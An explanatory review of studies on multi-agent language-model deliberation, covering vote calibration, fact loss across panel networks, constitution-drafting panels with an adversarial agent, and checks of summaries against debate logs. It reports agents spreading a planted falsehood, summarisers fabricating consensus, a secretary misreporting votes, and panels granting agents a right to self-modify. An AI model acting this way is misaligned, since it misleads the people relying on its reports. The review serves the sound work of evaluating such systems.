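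Vote share could understate or overstate the chance that an answer was right. On GSM8K's school maths problems, agents working separately gave many different wrong answers, so an answer with even a modest vote share was often right. On TruthfulQA, which asks about common misconceptions, agents in a chain converged on wrong answers, and the vote share was too high.

Averaged over the benchmarks, vote share differed from accuracy by 14.6 points after debate, 18.0 for separate answers and 19.5 in the chain. Exchange doesn't always make calibration worse, but this measure weights underconfidence and overconfidence equally, and overconfidence is the greater risk for a system that accepts answers automatically.

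Huang and colleagues also report that 32% of agents that were right on TruthfulQA when answering separately were wrong in the chain. They attribute this change to communication, but the rate was 23% in the hub network, where only the hub read other agents' answers. Most of the hub network's 23% must therefore be variation between runs, and much of the chain's 32% may be too.

CAGE-CAL is a trained correction model that compares each communicating panel with a separate run of the same agents. It cut the average gap from 18.0 points to 5.6, while a much simpler correction, which adjusted vote shares using questions with known answers, cut it to 7.0. CAGE-CAL was better at ranking answers, scoring a right answer above a wrong one 83.6% of the time, compared with 72.8% for vote share. Adding the separate run to an earlier version raised that figure by only 0.6 points, so most of the improvement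 came from other information about the agents and their network. The simple correction is probably enough for a first attempt, if the designer fits it to votes from the protocol in use.

### A test procedure

The test needs a fresh set of a few hundred questions with known answers.

1. Before running anything, fix the rules for reading answers, breaking ties and handling unreadable responses. Report unreadable responses separately for each condition.

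2. Start both the reflection run and the discussion from the same stored first answers, with the same instruction to answer again. The wording can matter a great deal. In *Not All Flips Are Conformity*, a neutral request to answer again changed 8.8% of answers on graduate-level science questions, while an explicit request to reconsider changed 16.7%.

3. For each run, count how many majority answers went from right to wrong and from wrong to right. Make the same table for individual agents.

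4. Count wrong unanimity as a share of all questions. Also record how often a unanimous answer is right, since that is what a user who sees a 3–0 vote needs to know.

5. Calculate the correlation between agents' right-or-wrong scores under each condition, including the first vote, and convert it to effective voters. Report it for all questions as well as for those that began in disagreement.

6. Record the tokens used, and add a vote with the same token budget as the discussion.

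7. Compare conditions question by question, and repeat the runs if the budget allows. Resample whole questions when calculating intervals, because answers from agents on the same panel aren't separate observations.

### One hundred invented questions

All numbers in this example are invented. Three agents answer 100 questions with two options each, then either reflect or discuss once.

| | First vote | Reflection | Discussion |
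|---|---|---|---|
| All three agents right | 51 | 52 | 60 |
| Two right | 23 | 22 | 14 |
| One right | 19 | 18 | 10 |
| None right (wrong unanimity) | 7 | 8 | 16 |
| Majority right | 74 | 74 | 74 |
| Majorities changed from right to wrong | – | 3 | 6 |
| Majorities changed from wrong to right | – | 3 | 6 |
| Correlation between agents' scores | 0.30 | 0.33 | 0.60 |
| Effective voters | 1.9 | 1.8 | 1.4 |
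| Tokens per question | 3,000 | 7,000 | 10,000 |

In every column, the majority is right on 74 questions and 218 of the 300 individual answers are right. A report that gave only accuracy and agreement would show that accuracy stayed the same after discussion while the number of unanimous panels rose from 60 to 76.

The panel is unanimously wrong on 16 questions after discussion, compared with 8 after reflection. A unanimous answer is right 52 times out of 60 (87%) after reflection but only 60 times out of 76 (79%) after discussion. Before seeing the vote, the odds that the majority is right are 74 to 26, or 2.8 to 1. A 3–0 vote raises those odds to 6.5 to 1 after reflection, a factor of 2.3, but only to 3.75 to 1 after discussion, a factor of 1.3.

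With 100 questions, the doubling could still be due to chance. Suppose six questions ended in wrong unanimity in both runs, ten only after discussion, and two only after reflection. If the two procedures were equally prone to wrong unanimity, a split at least as uneven as ten to two would occur about 4% of the time. That is a good reason to run more questions, but the harm can't yet be estimated precisely.

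The designer should return the first vote here, because it is equally accurate and uses the fewest tokens. Disagreement in the first vote also reveals more errors. If a person reviews every question on which the panel is split, they see 42 questions after the first vote, including 19 of the 26 that the majority gets wrong. After discussion, they see 24 questions, including only 10 of the 26 wrong answers. *Unanimity Without Persuasion* found the same problem with an automatic check, which corrected errors when it ran before the debate but had no effect afterwards. Any check that looks for disagreement should therefore use the stored first answers.

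## Deliberating on questions with no answer key

Suppose a town council asks a panel of agents whether to close the main street to cars. The answer depends on facts, such as how many shoppers arrive by car, and on how much weight the council gives to trade, safety and clean air. Without an answer key, nobody can count how many agents switched from right to wrong. Agreement is also harder to interpret. Anyone can check an answer of 11 fence posts by counting them, but a unanimous vote to close the street could mean that the agents weighed all the evidence or that they left out the awkward parts.

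A designer can still compare the first answers with the final text and record which facts, reasons and positions survived.

### Tracking facts and positions

*The Deliberative Illusion* (Wan, Wu and colleagues, 2026) made this comparison on 710 Reddit posts and 1,044 yes-or-no questions about contested news stories. The posts' writers asked whether they had behaved badly, and human judges disagreed on the answers. GPT-5 split each post into about 12 short factual statements and each news story into about 16. It marked about eight in each as critical, meaning that leaving them out could change the judgment. Human annotators agreed with these labels about 77% of the time.

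Each agent received some of the facts and was assigned a starting position of yes or no. It wrote a first answer that had to mention all its facts, then revised that answer over three exchanges. All agents on a panel ran on the same model. The panels used a complete network, a two-way chain, and a binary tree, in which each agent reads the one above it and up to two below.

The study measures lost facts with the Jaccard index, the number of items two sets share divided by the number that appear in either:

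J(X, Y) = |X ∩ Y| / |X ∪ Y|

System retention compares the panel's starting facts with those that at least one agent still mentions. Agent retention compares each agent's starting facts with those in its own latest text, then averages over the agents.

In one Reddit case, the writer had repeatedly told their boyfriend to renew his passport before a holiday and now planned to say nothing more. One agent started with six facts about the case. Its final text contained two of them and one it had learned from its peers. The starting and final sets together contain seven different facts and share two, so the agent's retention was 2/7, or 29%. Without the fact from its peers, it would have scored 2/6, or 33%.

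Agent retention therefore counts learning from peers as a loss. On the Reddit questions, agents started with an average of 4.3 of the 7.6 critical facts, so an agent that kept them all and learned the rest would score only about 57%. System retention avoids this problem because the panel as a whole starts with every fact.

The second outcome is stance entropy, which measures how evenly the agents are divided. If a share p of them answer yes, it is

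H = −p log p − (1 − p) log(1 − p)

With logarithms to base 2, H is 1 for an even split, 0.81 for a split of six to two and 0 for a unanimous panel. GPT-5 classified every text as yes or no, so the measure misses agents that become unsure. The agent in the passport case ended up with a middle position, preferring one last warning, but still counted as having reversed its position.

### Results on the three networks

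Before discussion, the panels mentioned practically all the critical facts. The table shows how many at least one agent still mentioned after three exchanges.

| Model and questions | Complete | Binary tree | Chain |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1, Reddit | 46.5% | 35.3% | 36.0% |
| GPT-4.1, news | 32.2% | 27.6% | 27.3% |
| Gemini 3 Flash, Reddit | 76.7% | 77.4% | 77.5% |
| Gemini 3 Flash, news | 64.8% | 61.9% | 63.2% |
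| Qwen 3.5 Flash, Reddit | 78.3% | 77.2% | 78.1% |
| Qwen 3.5 Flash, news | 71.5% | 70.2% | 70.9% |

The model mattered much more than the network. Only GPT-4.1's results differed by more than 3 points between networks. After one exchange, the chain had kept slightly more critical facts than the complete network in all six comparisons, but after three exchanges the complete network had kept more in five of them. Wan and colleagues also report that stance entropy fell steadily in the GPT-4.1 panels, so the agents moved towards agreement as they lost facts.

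Much of the loss depended on agents exchanging texts. In a reflection control on the news questions, GPT-4.1 panels lost 19% of the critical facts after three revisions, compared with 68% in the complete network. The instructions probably contributed too, because agents had to keep their known facts as far as possible but write only a single paragraph. GPT-4.1 tends to be brief, and its news summaries in a separate test averaged 87 words, compared with 133 for Qwen and 146 for Gemini. The revision prompts also contained only the agents' latest texts, without the original facts, so agents could not recover a fact that all of them had dropped.

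The missing facts often mattered. GPT-5 judged that the facts panel members still mentioned would, taken together, give a misleading picture in 64.5% of the Reddit cases and 58.4% of the news cases. A further test used only Reddit cases on which almost everyone agreed and a single model given the full text reached the accepted judgment. Panels got 19.2% of these wrong. Lost facts may explain some of those errors, but because the single model was right on every selected case, panels could only match it or do worse.

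Prompting agents to be stubborn kept their positions more varied but hardly changed how many facts they kept. A panel that mixed GPT-4.1, Gemini and Qwen kept 59.8% of the critical facts in the news cases, while panels that each used only one of these models averaged 56.2% on the complete network. Mixing the models therefore added little beyond including two that keep more facts, although Wan and colleagues credit the diversity of models.

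They also gave one agent a false story and an opposing position. The falsehood appeared in 58.9% of the panels' final outputs, even though GPT-4.1 had recognised every one of these stories as false when it could read the full article.

### Drafting a constitution

A discussion has more room to add something new when the task is to write an open-ended text. In *Can AI agents make law?*, Ricaud and Galushko (2026) had panels write constitutions for an imaginary nation of AI agents. In each of 40 sessions, one of six models played every role: five debaters with different outlooks, a neutral secretary and, in half the sessions, an authoritarian adversary called the Hegemon. Each session had five steps.

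1. The debaters separately drafted three or four articles each, and the secretary pooled them without names.
2. The debaters commented on the pool without seeing one another's comments, and the secretary summarised where they agreed and disagreed.
3. Each debater read the summary and wrote a final argument.
4. The secretary wrote the constitution from the summary and the final arguments, without the original proposals.
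5. The debaters voted for or against every clause and gave reasons.

Only about half of the resulting 627 clauses closely resembled an opening proposal from the same session. Ricaud and Galushko conclude that the constitutions were more than a selection of the first suggestions. But the secretary was condensing summaries into a few articles, so many of the other clauses could be reworded versions of opening proposals.

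A second test gives a better estimate of the debate's effect. For every session, two secretary models that had not taken part, Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, each wrote one constitution from the opening proposals alone and another from the debate material, under the same instructions. The share of clauses about non-discrimination rose from 4.2% without the debate to 6.9% with it, while the share about transparency fell from 14.3% to 11.5%. These shifts were larger than chance would produce, but no reported theme's share changed by more than 3 percentage points.

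The clauses at the end of the debate were also about as novel as those proposed at the start. The researchers measured novelty by how far each clause was from the most similar passages in 190 constitutional and human-rights documents and in five digital-rights texts, and found no significant difference.

The digital-rights expert had far more influence than the other regular debaters, supplying 36% of the clauses with an identifiable source, compared with about 15% for each of the others. Ricaud and Galushko attribute this to an accident of file names, which put the expert's proposals first in all 40 sessions. The expert could also look up reference documents, which the other regular debaters couldn't, so order may not fully explain the gap.

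### What became of the adversary

The Hegemon voted against 25.4% of clauses overall, but the rate depended on the model playing it. It opposed 94% with Z-AI's GLM-4.5-Air and none with Mistral or Elephant Alpha. With those last two models, its opening proposals were already as cooperative as the other agents', so it had abandoned its role before any peer could influence it.

The adversary had no detectable effect on the themes of the constitutions, even with the models that played it properly. It had one vote out of six, so it couldn't defeat a clause alone. It supplied 7% of the traceable clauses while attending only half the sessions. In the sessions it attended, its share was roughly 14%, about the same as an ordinary debater's. Ricaud and Galushko's description of it as absent from the text is therefore a little too strong, although some of its clauses came from the versions that had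 turned cooperative.

Someone who read only the GLM constitutions would not know that one participant had rejected nearly everything. Assigning an adversary therefore doesn't guarantee that anyone will object or that readers will see the objections.

### Good reasons to agree, and poor reasons to differ

Agents may converge because they have learned something. If one agent opposes closing the street because of a traffic count, and another points out that the count was done during a festival, the first agent should drop the objection. The final text can also leave out repetition and minor details without misleading anyone. Lower fact retention or stance entropy therefore doesn't prove there was a problem, but it is a reason to read the discussion.

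*Interaction Protocol Shapes Moral Judgment in Multi-Agent Debate* offers some evidence that when models come to agree on a verdict, their reasons can converge too. Pairs of models debated 1,000 Reddit dilemmas, and another model listed up to five values behind each verdict. The overlap between a pair's values rose by 30% to 60% when they started out disagreeing but reached consensus, and by 6% to 17% when they never agreed. This is consistent with real persuasion, but an agent can copy a peer's reasons as easily as its verdict.

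A placebo tests more directly whether the reasons matter. For its placebo, the debate experiment in Sajjadi Mohammadabadi's *What Does Multi-Agent Debate Actually Change?* (2026) uses filler about as long as the peer's argument.

Disagreement needs the same scrutiny. *Preserving Disagreement* (Sela, 2026) assigned values, such as security or simplicity, to seven agents and had them separately rank three policies after reading a debate. On a housing question, public housing won 23 of 25 runs when all seven agents ran on Mistral-7B. When each agent ran on a different small model, rent control won 15 of 35 runs, public housing won 12, deregulation won 3, and 5 were ties.

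The mixed panels were more varied, but some of the variety came from the models rather than the values, because three agents with the same assigned value behaved differently. Claude Sonnet 4 scored how faithfully each agent reasoned from its assigned value. Only 34% of the pairs of values that should conflict produced a disagreement in which both agents reasoned faithfully. Giving more weight to agents that reasoned faithfully made first choices less concentrated for a child-welfare question (from 46.1% to 40.8% on Sela's scale) but slightly more concentrated for housing (from 22.9% to 26.6%). Sela recommends reporting the weighted and unweighted results together.

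### Keeping a record of facts and objections

The first answers contain nearly all the starting facts, so the program can turn them into a list before the first exchange. Each entry should give the fact or objection, its source and the position it supports. The program can show this list to every agent in every round. Wan and colleagues propose shared evidence lists of this kind but did not test them, so we can only infer that a list would prevent the losses they measured. *Does Recursive Knowledge Construction Help Agents Verify Consensus Claims in Science?* (2026) describes a similar record for an agent that checks scientific claims. The record stores facts outside the prompt, so the model can't gradually lose them by paraphrasing.

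Telling agents to voice dissent may make the list more complete. Mansuri, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-agent discussion gains less when dissent is withheld*, found that discussion improved accuracy more when agents were told not to withhold dissent. Applying this finding to questions of value is also an inference.

Researchers have tested one way of checking the final text against the record. Masłowski and Chudziak (2026), in *Towards Mitigating Fabricated Consensus*, simulated a crisis committee that had to divide a fixed budget. One model summarised the debate, and a stronger one checked each sentence against the debate log and source documents. Their score is

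provenance fidelity = supported sentences / all sentences

When conflict was severe, the first drafts averaged 0.29. The program sent unsupported sentences back for correction up to three times, which raised the average to 0.62. If a draft still scored below 0.95, the program published a report of the unresolved claims instead. This happened in 75% of the severe conflicts.

These first drafts may have been unusually poor, because the prompt pushed for a consensus and gave the summariser no way to report that there was none. The same model checked and scored the drafts, so human readers need to confirm the improvement. The choice of checker mattered, because when the summariser's own model checked the drafts, it approved unsound compromises 85.6% of the time.

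Provenance fidelity doesn't detect omissions. Suppose the first answers about the main street contain 12 facts and objections, and the final text covers five of them in eight sentences, all supported. Its provenance fidelity is 8/8, or 100%, but its coverage is 5/12, or 42%. A designer should calculate both and have a person read the seven missing items. Some will be trivial. Others will have been refuted, and the record should show which argument refuted each one. But if the missing items include the only estimate of lost trade, the text needs revision. This coverage check combines the two studies' measures, and neither study tested it.

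### Publishing minority positions

The final output should state the majority's recommendation, the vote, and each minority position with its strongest reason and the facts behind it. A program should count the votes, because the secretary in the constitution study misreported some of them. *KITA AI* (Mayoral-Macau, Lai and colleagues, 2026) describes a policy system that reports disagreement as a result in its own right, along with the reasons for each position. In its debates, an objection must quote the argument it attacks, and it succeeds if nobody answers it. The paper reports no measurements of whether the system improves decisions.

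The closest test is a small survey by Masłowski and Chudziak, who showed 33 people, mostly students and graduates, the debate records and two possible reports. In a deadlocked case, people rated their trust in the report that stated the deadlock at 3.27 out of 5 on average, compared with 2.45 for the one with an invented compromise. In a less divided case, trust was similar for both reports. The results support reporting a deadlock openly, but the survey didn't test publishing a minority statement beside a majority decision.

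No record of the discussion can include an objection that nobody raised. In the constitution study, 41 of the 49 clauses about self-modification made it a right for agents, and no session produced a boundary between learning from experience and rewriting one's own goals. Someone who knows the subject should therefore read the list before the first exchange and add any missing facts and objections.
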